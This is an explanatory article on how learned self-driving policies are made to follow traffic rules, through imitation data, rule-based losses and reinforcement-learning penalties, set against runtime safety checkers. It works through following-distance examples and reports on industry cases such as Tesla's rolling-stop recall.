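# Training learned driving systems to obey traffic rules versus enforcing the rules at runtime

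## What it means for a learned driving system to obey a traffic rule

Older driving systems relied mostly on rules that engineers wrote by hand. A learned system instead controls the car through a policy, a function fitted to data that turns what the car senses into a planned path or control commands. No part of the policy corresponds to a paragraph of the traffic code. Training adjusts the policy's internal weights until its outputs score well on some measure, so it follows the code only as far as that measure happened to favour doing so. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a benchmark for compliance with road signs, describes learned planners as leaving traffic regulations out of the training objective, so that compliance is either implicit or depends on filtering the planned paths afterwards. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, regard this as the main reason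 automated cars break traffic law on public roads. They note that a human driver has to pass a knowledge exam and a road test, while a driving model faces nothing comparable.

### One decision, from sensors to brakes

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, divides driving into sensing, planning and acting. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) behind a van, sensing estimates that the van is 30 metres ahead in the same lane and also moving at 20 m/s. Planning produces the car's motion for the next few seconds, such as holding speed or easing off. Acting converts that plan into throttle, steering and brake pressure. Some policies span more than one stage. The policy trained in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic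 Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) takes in a camera image, the vehicle's state and a navigation instruction, and outputs throttle and steering values directly.

A rule about following distance can enter this chain at four places, and the earliest is the data. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what human or expert drivers did in recorded situations. The policy will tend to keep whatever following distance those drivers kept, even if they tailgated. Developers can crudely teach it the law by choosing which recordings to keep.

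They can also change the loss, the error that training minimizes. In plain imitation, the loss measures how far the policy's output differs from the recorded driver's actions. A rule-based loss adds a term that increases when the output breaks a written rule, so the policy is penalized for tailgating even if it copies the recorded driver exactly.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning (RL) to train a policy to follow rules. The policy learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to collect as much reward as possible, and developers can subtract a penalty from the reward when it breaks a rule or comes too close to harm. Rule-following learned through data, loss or reward is trained-in compliance. It is in the policy's weights, and nothing corrects it on the road.

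The last place for a rule is after the policy, in a runtime checker. This separate component tests each plan while the car drives and can reject or change it. Engineers also call it a shield, a safety filter, a guardrail or a validation layer. Behind the van, it would compare the 30 metres with the gap the rule requires before the car acted on the plan. If it rejects the plan, the car carries out a fallback, often braking to a stop. Some checkers have mathematical guarantees that hold under stated assumptions.

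### Turning legal text into a test

Before a driving system can use a traffic rule explicitly, rather than just imitate habits in recorded driving, someone has to write the rule in a form that a program can evaluate. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". According to Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, the rules are fuzzy because courts have to be able to judge cases on thin evidence. An automated car records the traffic around it, so an exact version becomes usable. For German motorways, they first collect the relevant statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then restate each rule in precise ordinary language, including when it applies, so that lawyers can check the restatement. Finally, they define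 the measurable pieces, such as "in the same lane" or "in front of", and combine them into a logical formula.

The result has two parts, a condition for when the rule applies and a statement of what it then requires. The condition can be harder to get right than it looks. Jian and colleagues split a body of Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and matched each to the driving situations it covers, using a catalogue of 227 categories. An off-the-shelf language model given the same task found about 96% of the correct matches, but only about 19% of the matches it proposed were right. It tended to match any provision that mentioned traffic lights to junctions and pedestrian crossings, whether or not the text made that connection. The researchers' own method raised the share of proposed matches that were right to 76%, so about a quarter were still wrong.

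Dagda and colleagues account for whether a rule applies by classifying each rule as inactive, satisfied or violated. The policy gets no credit for inactive rules during training. Without the inactive category, a car on an empty road would keep getting credit for yielding to pedestrians when none were present.

Once a rule applies, a yes-or-no answer to whether the car obeys it is often too coarse. The margin is a signed number for how comfortably the car satisfies the rule (positive) or how badly it breaks it (negative). *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* (Gressenbuch and Althoff) calls this the "robustness degree" and calculates it for several German motorway rules. For a speed limit, the margin is the limit minus the speed, so under a limit of 30 m/s, a car doing 28 m/s has a margin of +2 and a car doing 33 m/s has a margin of −3. If two requirements must both hold, the combined margin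 is the smaller of the two, and if either is enough, it is the larger. For a rule that covers every nearby vehicle, the margin is the smallest one for any of those vehicles. Margins in different units, such as metres and metres per second, need rescaling before they can be compared. Margins are useful for training because they show that −1 is better than −3, while a yes-or-no test fails both. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) uses margins as the reward for a similar reason, and adds that a yes-or-no test cannot allow for reasonable departures, such as briefly exceeding the limit to avoid an obstacle.

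A speed limit is among the simplest traffic rules to check, because it only requires comparing a number from a sign or map with one from the speedometer. The rule for passing a school bus is harder to check because it depends on the order of events. Under the Texas Transportation Code's *Passing a School Bus; Offense*, a driver approaching a bus that has stopped for students with its signals on must stop, and may not proceed until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals to go, or the signals go out. Moving past the flashing lights is therefore lawful if the bus driver waved the car on two seconds ago and an offence otherwise, but a single camera frame may look identical in both cases. The conditions also vary by state. The Georgia Department of Driver Services, in *Failure to Stop for Buses Brings Points/Fines* (2026), tells drivers to wait until the bus moves or its signals go off and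 all passengers have cleared the roadway. A car programmed only with the Texas conditions could set off as the lights went out, with a child still crossing.

These rules are usually written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time, such as "always", "at some point", "until" and "at least once in the past three seconds", to the ordinary connectives (and, or, not, if). The Texas rule becomes roughly "always, if there is a stopped bus ahead with its signals on, stop, and stay stopped until one of the three releases occurs". Esterle and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not the amount of time between them. Maierhofer and colleagues use metric temporal logic, which can attach time limits. Their rule on following distance needs a time limit because it allows a car three seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in and shrinks it.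 Gressenbuch and Althoff use signal temporal logic, which returns a margin instead of true or false.

Formal notation does not help when a rule has no clear definition. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires self-driving cars to be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that no clear definition of that standard emerged when the British government asked for views. The draft principles therefore describe behaviours, including vehicle control, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The government also left out a numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce meaningful statistics. On this view, obeying the traffic code is only one part of careful driving, so a policy could pass every formal test of the code and still not drive carefully.

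### The following-distance example

Following distance sits between the speed limit and "careful". The Texas Transportation Code's *Following Distance* section requires an "assured clear distance", enough for the driver to stop safely given the speed, the traffic and the state of the road. It contains no figure. To get one, engineers pick a worst case: the leading vehicle brakes hard to a standstill, and the car behind carries on at its current speed for a moment before it brakes too. The safe gap is the road the following car uses up, less the road the leading vehicle covers while stopping:

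safe gap = v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles, t is the response time, and b and B are the rates at which the following and leading vehicles brake. For the car and the van, v and u are both 20 m/s. If t is 0.5 seconds, b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², the car covers 10 metres before it reacts and 50 metres while braking, and the van stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is 10 + 50 − 25 = 35 metres. The actual gap is 30 metres, so the margin is −5 metres.

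The formula above simplifies the one published by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who let the following car speed up during the response time because it may have been accelerating when the trouble began. At 2 m/s² of acceleration, the safe gap in the example grows from 35 to about 40 metres; at zero, their formula reduces to the one above. Maierhofer and colleagues use the same equation as the example but assume much stronger braking by the following car (10 m/s², against 10.5 for the vehicle ahead) and a response time of 0.3 seconds. With those values, the safe gap between the car and the van drops to about 7 metres, and the margin changes from −5 to +23 metres.

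Two teams can therefore formalise the same legal duty with the same equation and reach opposite verdicts on the same car, because most of the legal content is in the values they choose for t, b and B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help settle such values because they involve a trade-off. A high B covers more emergencies but makes the car overcautious, and an infinite B would make it treat every vehicle ahead as stationary.

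Human drivers do not reliably meet even the lenient version. Maierhofer and colleagues examined more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all recorded on German motorways, and found that 62.9% kept the safe distance, 77.9% kept to the speed limit, and only 36.6% obeyed every rule tested. A policy that imitated these drivers perfectly would break the law about as often.

### Broken rules, crashes and limits

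A car with a margin of −5 metres has broken the rule, but whether it crashes depends on what the van does. If the van drives on, there is no collision. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the car stops with about 3 metres to spare. If it brakes at the full 8 m/s², the car hits it at roughly 6 m/s, or 23 km/h. Dagda and colleagues likewise count failing to slow down when the rule on yielding applies as a violation, whether or not anyone gets hit. A car can also be in a collision without having broken a rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car surrounded by others on a motorway, where no action of its own can rule out a collision.

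Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats safety and legality as separate requirements. A self-driving vehicle must be able to travel "safely", to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act does not require zero infractions, but a single one gives the minister grounds to suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Tests also need to track both safety and legality. Scoring single predictions against recordings can give the margin at each moment, but developers need a closed-loop test, in which the policy's own actions change what happens next, to find out whether a gap that is 5 metres too short recovers or closes.

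A rule can also be either a soft preference or a hard limit. Huang and colleagues point out that a planner can apply the speed limit as a penalty, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh, or as a filter, which removes speeding plans altogether. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, describes a planner that makes nearly every rule soft. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers of penalty and reserves hard limits for the vehicle's acceleration, steering and speed. Even collision avoidance is soft, though it carries the largest penalty. Keeping a gap to other vehicles is in the tier with the smallest penalty, whereas Huang and colleagues rank safe distance first. The planner logs how far it relaxed each rule, so an engineer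 can check afterwards.

The example shows a practical reason to make a rule soft. The car is already 5 metres short, so every available plan starts in violation, and a filter that required a positive margin from the first instant would reject them all. A usable hard limit therefore has to define what counts as recovery. Penalties in training raise the opposite worry, because they only make violations less likely without ruling them out.

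Developers can train a driving system to obey traffic rules and rely on that training, add a runtime checker between the learned policy and the vehicle's controls, or do both. Advocates of these approaches disagree about three questions: whether trained-in compliance holds in rare situations, what a runtime checker misses, and which approach gives stronger assurance, meaning a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that the system will behave acceptably in use.

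## The case for teaching the rules in training, beginning with rule-based losses

Tesla, the London company Wayve, and Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks and robotaxis, want driving to be learned end to end, with one training process adjusting everything between the sensors and the controls. When the policy makes an error in training, the correction runs back through the whole network, so engineers don't have to specify what the perception part passes to the steering part. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* contrasts these companies with Waymo, whose head of onboard software says purely end-to-end systems don't meet Waymo's safety standard. But Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo also trains its driving model end to end, though it builds the model from three modules that engineers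 can test one at a time.

### Why these companies distrust hand-written rules

Their main argument is that exceptions to the rules are hard to write by hand. Tesla used to write its driving logic that way, and its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference in 2025 that "codifying human values was really difficult". One of his examples is a large puddle beside an empty oncoming lane. The rule is to keep to one's own side, but a person who can see far enough ahead will drive around the water. To allow this, an engineer would need thresholds for the puddle's size and how far the car can see, and an estimate of how fast an unseen car might arrive. The next odd case would need its own thresholds. Elluswamy wrote that such trade-offs "cannot be easily written down in traditional programming logic", according to the text of his post reproduced in the blog *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous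 Driving*. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that he calls them "mini-trolley problems" and says a network trained on human driving learns the values people apply to them.

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes a similar case in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast interview from late 2025. On a drive that day, the car met a road worker who was unrolling something at a pedestrian crossing and did not intend to step out. A car that followed a literal rule about yielding at crossings would wait there, while a driver would tell from the worker's posture that it was safe to go past.

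The companies also expect a learned rule to produce better driving than an imposed one. A learned rule shapes the whole plan, so the policy can prepare for it several seconds ahead. Kendall describes Wayve's car edging forward at a blind turn until it could see, and slowing in fog to suit the visibility. He calls both behaviours emergent and credits them to training the system to predict how a scene will develop. Tesla's *Article 39*, which argues for exemptions from European rules on driver assistance, makes a broader claim, listing anticipation, safe distances, smoothness and obedience to traffic rules and signals among the "natural emergent properties" of imitating good drivers.

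If the policy already follows the rule, nothing has to override it at runtime. Kendall complains that people still ask for end-to-end AI "with hard constraints", and says that hybrids of learned and rule-based driving often get "the worst of both worlds". He does not explain why, but one reason is that after an override, the policy has to continue from a position it did not plan for and may rarely have met in training. *TrafficSignBench* adds that filtering plans afterwards requires extra computation and can itself fail when conditions differ from the training data.

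Much of this rests on the companies' own descriptions. Waabi gives the least detail. On its website, it promises "a single, verifiable end-to-end AI model" and calls the system "fully interpretable", but offers little support for either claim. Kendall gives more detail, and one of his observations counts against the idea that traffic law simply emerges. Wayve measures safety, "flow" (how smooth the ride is) and "utility", which covers navigation, road signs and local driving culture. Safety and flow carried over to new countries almost unchanged, but utility did not. When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of new data to get within 10% of its best performance. Its cars learned to turn right at a red light there, then had to learn not to in Germany.

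Traffic rules were therefore among the things that transferred poorly to a new country. Kendall says later countries took far less data, which counts in favour of learning. Still, adapting a hand-written rule about turning on red to another country means changing only one line. He also accepts that a developer cannot "just pump more data in" and hope the errors disappear.

### What imitation alone teaches

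A policy that imitates human drivers learns their violations along with their skill. In a study by Maierhofer and colleagues, most motorway drivers broke at least one rule. Compliance may be worse at stop signs, where the law requires a full halt but most drivers slow to walking pace, look and continue without stopping.

Tesla first put this habit into its cars deliberately, in ordinary code. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a "rolling stop" feature that the company released in October 2020 to testers of its Full Self-Driving software. If the driver had enabled the feature, the car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), provided that it was already below that speed, it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists, visibility was sufficient, and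 the roads all had limits of 30 mph or less. Otherwise it stopped fully. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022, decided on a recall the day after the second meeting, and switched the feature off with a software update. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes connected with the feature.

The episode complicates the arguments on both sides. Tesla's engineers wrote an exception that human drivers make to a traffic rule as seven conditions with sensible-looking limits, so at least some exceptions can be coded. The exception was also illegal, but because it was a distinct feature, the regulator could discuss its operating limits and Tesla could remove it separately.

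A learned system has no such switch. In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, livestreamed a drive in a car running version 12 of the software, which replaced more than 300,000 lines of control code with a network trained on video. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk saying that no line of code tells the car to halt at a stop sign. Elluswamy, who was also in the car, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop. Musk added that Tesla had "artificially" trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. At one junction the car slowed, crossed the painted line and kept going.

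Little more than that is well established. Kothari gives the figure as the share of people who stop at stop signs, while Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* gives it as the share who come to a complete halt at all of them, a much stricter standard. In Notebookcheck's account, Musk also said 5% before his colleague corrected him. Neither article explains what the artificial training consisted of. The obvious method would be to select recordings with full stops or repeat them more often, but neither article reports that Tesla did so.

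Suppose that 5,000 of a million recorded stops, or 0.5%, are complete. If developers keep only those, they discard 99.5% of the recordings, and a situation that occurs once in a thousand stops, such as a cyclist cutting the corner in the rain, is left with about five examples. They could instead keep every recording and include each full stop 199 times, which would make full stops half of the training set.

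Even then the policy may not stop. If it is trained to minimise squared error on speed, it will output the average speed of the drivers in situations it can't tell apart. If drivers stop at the line in half the recordings and cross it at 2 m/s in the other half, the policy will output 1 m/s, a slower rolling stop that is still illegal and that no driver made. A policy that instead samples from the recorded behaviours would still roll through about half the time.

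Choosing recordings also means deciding which laws the system learns to obey. Business Insider interviewed current and former Tesla staff (17 people, according to InsideEVs) who label video from customers' cars. Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* quotes the finding that some were told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs so that the system would not learn to obey them. One former worker understood the aim to be a car that would "drive like a human would". These are some workers' recollections and do not establish how Tesla trains its current software.

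Tesla's European filing asks that the car be allowed to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match surrounding traffic. To support this, it presents 708 randomly chosen samples in which the car was over the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was travelling no faster than the median vehicle around it. This is good evidence that the policy has learned to match traffic, but no evidence that it has learned the speed limit. A driver can make the car depart further from the rules by changing a setting. Fast Company (2025) reports that cars in Tesla's "Mad Max" setting roll through stop signs, and that one driver filmed the car going 82 mph in a 65 mph zone. NHTSA is separately investigating possible traffic violations by the system (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

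### Adding the rule to the training error

A developer who wants the skill in the recordings without the violations can keep the recordings unchanged and change what training minimises. A rule-based loss does this, and it is calculated from the margin.

The developer first writes the margin as a differentiable function of the policy's output, so that a computer can calculate how a small change in the planned speed or path changes the margin. Training needs this because at each step the software uses slopes to calculate which way to adjust every weight in the network to reduce the error, and a yes-or-no test has no usable slope.

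Next, the developer penalises only violations. The penalty is max(0, −margin), which is 5 when the margin is −5 metres and zero whenever the car obeys the rule. Without that cut-off, training would keep lowering the loss by widening a gap that was already legal, until the car drove slowly and far behind the other traffic.

Finally, the developer multiplies the penalty by a weight w and adds it to the imitation error:

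total loss = imitation error + w × max(0, −margin)

The first rules that developers turned into losses were about geometry and had little to do with the traffic code. The usual reference is ChauffeurNet, which Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale built at Waymo in 2018. They found that imitation was not enough even with some 30 million examples, so they added losses that grew when the planned path overlapped another vehicle or left the road. *MAPLE* (2026), an end-to-end planner, still combines the error against the recorded path with one penalty for collisions and another for leaving the drivable area.

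### The following-distance rule as a loss

The car from the running example is 30 metres behind the van, and both are doing 20 m/s. Suppose that the recorded driver simply held that speed, and that the policy has one number to choose, its own speed v. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s², the safe gap is 0.5v + v²/8 − 25 metres, which comes to 35 at the current speed. Training then minimises

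(v − 20)² + w × max(0, safe gap − 30)

When w is zero, the policy copies the driver and stays 5 metres short of the safe gap. Raising w makes slowing down worthwhile, because near 20 m/s each 1 m/s reduction in speed shortens the safe gap by about 5.5 metres, while the squared imitation error hardly grows at first. The policy slows until a further small reduction in speed would add as much imitation error as it removes in penalty. For w = 0.1, it settles at about 19.7 m/s.

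| Weight w | Best speed (m/s) | Safe gap at that speed (m) | Still short by (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 35.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 19.73 | 33.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 19.46 | 32.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 19.20 | 30.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.353 | 19.07 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 19.07 | 30.0 | 0 |

With any weight below about 0.35, the policy still breaks the rule, even though training has found the policy that minimizes the loss. Raising the weight further above that value changes nothing, because the penalty is already zero and the imitation term holds the speed where it is.

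The compliant solution supports what the end-to-end companies say about smoothness. The car gives up 0.93 m/s, or a little over 3 km/h. Held at that speed, it would drop back to 35 metres in just over five seconds, and could then match the van again. A passenger would probably not notice. (A real policy plans a path over several seconds and cannot change speed instantly, but the balance works the same way.)

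The weight that works here does not carry over to other situations. If the car were 20 metres behind the van, full compliance would need a speed of 17.1 m/s and a weight of about 1.2. With a weight of 0.353, the policy would still slow only to 19.07 m/s and stay 10 metres short of compliance, because the penalty per metre is the same whether the violation is slight or serious.

Squaring the penalty fixes that, but the push toward compliance then shrinks to nothing as the violation approaches zero, so the policy always settles slightly on the wrong side of the line. In the 30-metre case, a squared penalty leaves the car 1.3 metres short at w = 0.1 and about 17 centimetres short at w = 1. Developers can train for a larger gap than the law requires, so that the car still keeps the legal gap despite the leftover error, but they have to guess how much to add.

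The weight w sets how much metres of missing gap count relative to squared differences in speed. Traffic codes don't specify it, so someone picks it by trying values and looking at the results. The numbers in the rule itself matter as much. With the values that Maierhofer and colleagues assume, the penalty is zero at every weight, so the policy copies the driver.

### Rules about time

The penalty above applies to a single instant, but many traffic rules concern a stretch of time. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, 2020) presents a general way to turn temporal-logic formulas into differentiable functions that can be used to train a network. It uses signal temporal logic because linear temporal logic works on discrete states and so has no gradients.

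Their software turns each operator in a formula into a step in a calculation, in the same form that deep-learning libraries use for neural networks. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest. The software can then work backwards from the final margin to find how each point on the planned path affects it. The computation required grows in proportion to the length of the formula and at most with the square of the length of the path. They tried the method on motion planning, fitting models to data and predicting intent, all small robotics problems compared with a full driving policy.

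The choice of operator changes what the policy learns. A plan for the car behind the van might have margins of −5, −3, −1 and +1 metres at successive seconds. The plan scores −5 under "always keep the safe gap". It scores +1 and incurs no penalty under "restore the safe gap within three seconds", which is the allowance Maierhofer and colleagues make after a cut-in.

The "always" version has a subtler fault. Its score comes entirely from the first instant, which has already happened, so small changes to the rest of the path leave the score at −5. Training therefore gets no direction for improving the plan, even though the plan could recover faster. Leung and colleagues provide smoothed versions of the minimum and maximum, which let the other moments affect the score but make the margin approximate.

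### Learning from a program that scores plans

Some rules are hard to handle this way because the program that checks them is full of branches and look-ups. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses such programs as teachers instead. Its planner considers many candidate paths and learns from both human driving and rule-based programs that grade the paths on separate measures. The network has several output heads that learn to match those grades. Training needs slopes only inside the network, so the grading programs can contain any number of branches and look-ups. Li and colleagues present this as a replacement for correcting plans afterwards, and their system won the Navsim driving challenge. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) added grades for traffic lights, lane keeping and a broader measure of comfort, which the earlier metrics had left out.

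On the road, such a planner relies on a learned estimate of the rulebook, because the original programs run only in training. The estimate can be wrong, most likely for paths and scenes unlike those the teachers scored.

Teaching a policy to recognise what the rules refer to also helps. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained several planners to identify traffic elements explicitly and to plan with that information. Their scores on a rule-based measure rose by roughly 10 points, and they improved at avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, keeping to the correct direction of travel and obeying lights. The paper suggests that the extra supervision helps a model "internalize traffic rules", but the planners may simply have been missing red lights that they can now detect. The difference affects where to spend effort, because penalising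 a policy for running red lights will not help if it cannot tell when the light is red.

### What a rule-based loss gained in 2026

Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Learning to Explain While Planning* and reported results before and after fine-tuning. They started from an existing diffusion planner, a network that turns random noise into a path by repeated refinement, and fine-tuned a small set of added parameters with six penalties. The penalties cover collisions, lane boundaries, the speed limit, the car's physical limits, comfort and progress along the route. Each is smoothed and squared, and stays close to zero while the plan obeys the rule. Because the penalties differ in size, they rescaled each by its recent average before weighting it. The weights are 2.5 for collisions, 1.5 for progress and 0.8 for the speed limit, the same as for comfort.

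They then tested the planner in closed loop on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, with simulated traffic that responds to the car. The scores are out of 100 and are listed first for the original planner, then for the planner trained with the rule-based losses.

| Test set | Overall | Collisions | Progress | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 82.70 → 81.37 | 92.98 → 94.01 | 96.60 → 94.90 | 98.29 → 98.87 |
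| Random scenes | 82.82 → 84.48 | 94.06 → 96.36 | 97.70 → 96.93 | 97.07 → 97.98 |
| Hard scenes | 68.94 → 70.62 | 86.95 → 92.10 | 92.65 → 90.07 | 97.39 → 98.29 |

The penalties improved compliance as intended. On the hard scenes, the collision score closed about two-fifths of its gap to a perfect 100, a large gain for light fine-tuning. Speed-limit scores rose on every set but never reached 100. Progress fell on every set, and on the validation set it fell enough to lower the overall score. As in the following-distance example, but on a larger scale, the loss improved compliance while worsening something else the developer wanted.

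A planner can improve its collision score without keeping a lawful following distance. The collision penalty requires a gap of half a metre plus an amount that depends on how fast the car is gaining on the other vehicle. The car and the van are travelling at the same speed, so the required gap is half a metre, and the car could sit one metre from the van's bumper at 72 km/h without any collision penalty. A safe-distance law accounts for the possibility that the van brakes hard, while this formula covers only whether the two are converging now. A developer could use the stricter formula, but any claim that a policy has "learned the rules" depends on how accurately the formulas in its loss represent those rules.

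Ye and colleagues also trained a second small network to estimate how strongly each rule influences the current plan. This network doesn't change the plan, but it gives engineers a partial view of each rule's effect, which would otherwise be hidden in the planner's weights.

### Situations and reactions missing from the recordings

Ye and colleagues argue that rule-based losses let a planner go beyond what people demonstrated, and they are right in one respect. Pure imitation needs recordings of drivers doing the correct thing, whereas a rule-based loss can use a recording of a driver tailgating because the formula supplies the correction. For stop signs, this makes the 99.5% of recordings that show a rolling stop usable.

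A rule-based loss still needs the relevant situation to appear in training. If no training scene contains a school bus with its signals on, the penalty for passing one is always zero and has no effect on the weights. Including the rule in the loss can then give the false impression that the policy has learned it. ChauffeurNet faced an early form of this problem. Good drivers seldom leave the road or hit anything, so the new penalties had little to act on, and the team altered recorded paths to create near-collisions and excursions off the road. This works for mishaps that a developer can produce by shifting a car sideways, but creating a plausible scene with a school bus and children around it is harder.

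Recorded traffic also does not react to the policy's actions. Ye and colleagues treat the paths of other vehicles as fixed when they calculate the collision penalty, as a loss computed on recordings generally must. Suppose the policy learns to slow to 19.07 m/s and open the gap behind the van. The neighbouring cars in the recording carry on as before, but on a busy motorway one of them may move into the gap and make the margin negative again. Training has not covered what happens next, because the policy's choices never changed the scene.

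The nuPlan results give some idea of how much this can matter. When the test replayed the human driver's recorded path among vehicles that responded to it, the path scored only 68.80 on the hard scenes, slightly below the learned planner's score before any rules were added. The people had presumably driven well enough in the original traffic, but their paths no longer fitted once the other vehicles behaved differently. Following distance is especially prone to this problem because the right gap depends on what the vehicle ahead does. Dagda and colleagues found that even with reinforcement learning, it remained a challenge for every training method they compared.

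## Reinforcement learning with penalties for violations in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions change the scene it learns from. The policy picks an action, a simulator moves the car and the traffic around it, and a program calculates the reward. After many such steps, the learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and less likely if they led to less. If the car drops back from the van and another vehicle takes the space, the policy must respond to that vehicle, and the rewards that follow count towards its total.

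The algorithm needs only the size of the reward and not its slope, so the rules don't have to be written as differentiable functions.

Training a planner in traffic that reacts to it seems to help. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tested planners on nuPlan with surrounding vehicles that replayed recordings, and again with vehicles that responded to the car. Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitation, scored 89.6 points in replayed traffic and 82.7 in responsive traffic. Their own planner, CaRL, which learned by reinforcement, scored 91.3 and 90.6. About half of CaRL's training runs used the same kind of responsive traffic as the test, which gave it an advantage.

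A simulator can also stage crashes that nobody could record on purpose. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a self-driving truck company's account of its own method, gives the example of ordering 60% of the simulated vehicles to change lane at the same moment. (Advocates of runtime checking reply that serious crashes are still too rare in training to give a clear signal.)

### A fixed penalty sets a price

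In the simplest design, the penalty is a fixed amount. Suppose the car behind the van earns one point per metre of progress and loses c points for every second in which its margin is negative. Widening the gap from 30 to 35 metres means about 5 metres less progress, so the car gives up about 5 points once. If it stays at 30 metres, it loses c points every second it follows the van.

If the simulation lasts a minute, dropping back earns more reward than tailgating when the penalty weight c is above about 0.08. If it lasts 15 seconds, as nuPlan's scenes do, c has to be above about 0.3. With c at 0.2, a policy therefore learns to keep a lawful gap in the long simulation but to tailgate in the short one. The developer has to choose a weight, as with a rule-based loss, but here the right weight also depends on the length of time over which reward is counted.

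In *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing the reward weights. Their reward gives safety a weight of 0.4, progress 0.3, and comfort and certainty about the scene 0.15 each. The safety part covers lane keeping, distance to others, red lights and stop lines. Raising the weight on progress to 0.5 increased route completion by 2.1% and added 0.002 collisions per kilometre, an increase of at least a third over the full system's rate of 0.005 or 0.006.

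### A limit on the rate of violations

In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer sets a limit on violations instead of a price. Training looks for the policy with the most reward among those whose expected cost stays under the limit. A common way to do this is to train on reward − λ × cost and adjust the multiplier λ as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − limit))

η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the limit is 0.01 violations per kilometre, the policy currently averages 0.03, and η is 10. Then λ rises by 10 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.2, and the penalty for breaking the rule is larger in the next round. If the rate later drops to 0.005, λ falls by 0.05. The max keeps λ from going below zero, which would reward the policy for breaking rules. Uddin and colleagues include such penalties, called Lagrangian penalties, alongside their weighted reward.

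A limit is easier to discuss than a weight, because a regulator can judge whether 0.01 violations per kilometre is acceptable but can hardly judge a weight of 0.353. However, the limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it without ever obeying a rare rule. For example, a rule such as stopping for a school bus might apply once per 1,000 km. A policy that breaks it every time commits 0.001 violations per kilometre, a tenth of the limit. It could break nine more such rules every time without exceeding the limit. Training won't correct this, because λ keeps falling while the total is below the limit.

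Developers can set a separate limit for each rule and measure how often the system breaks the rule when it applies. A system that always breaks the school-bus rule then has a 100% violation rate for that rule and exceeds the limit. Developers can also make school buses far more common in the simulator than on the road. Both methods, like a rule-based loss, require training scenes that include school buses.

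### Self-play without human data

The largest experiment so far used fixed penalties. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple in the Gigaflow simulator. In self-play, copies of the policy control all the road users, so the traffic improves as the policy does. Gigaflow ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single eight-GPU machine, and its training used no recordings of human driving.

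The researchers gave each copy randomly chosen penalty weights so that they wouldn't all drive alike. Some drove cautiously and others tended to run red lights. The policy received its own weights as input but not its neighbours', so it had to allow for different driving styles. Up to 5% of the vehicles occasionally failed to detect others, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason.

The reward function rewarded reaching waypoints and moving forward. It penalised collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, driving against the lane direction and crossing the stop line at a red light. It had no term for the speed limit or following distance. It is unclear whether it penalised running stop signs, because the main text mentions such a penalty but the list of reward formulas includes one only for red lights, not stop signs. The policy committed almost no stop-sign violations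 when tested in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, which would be surprising if nothing in training had discouraged them.

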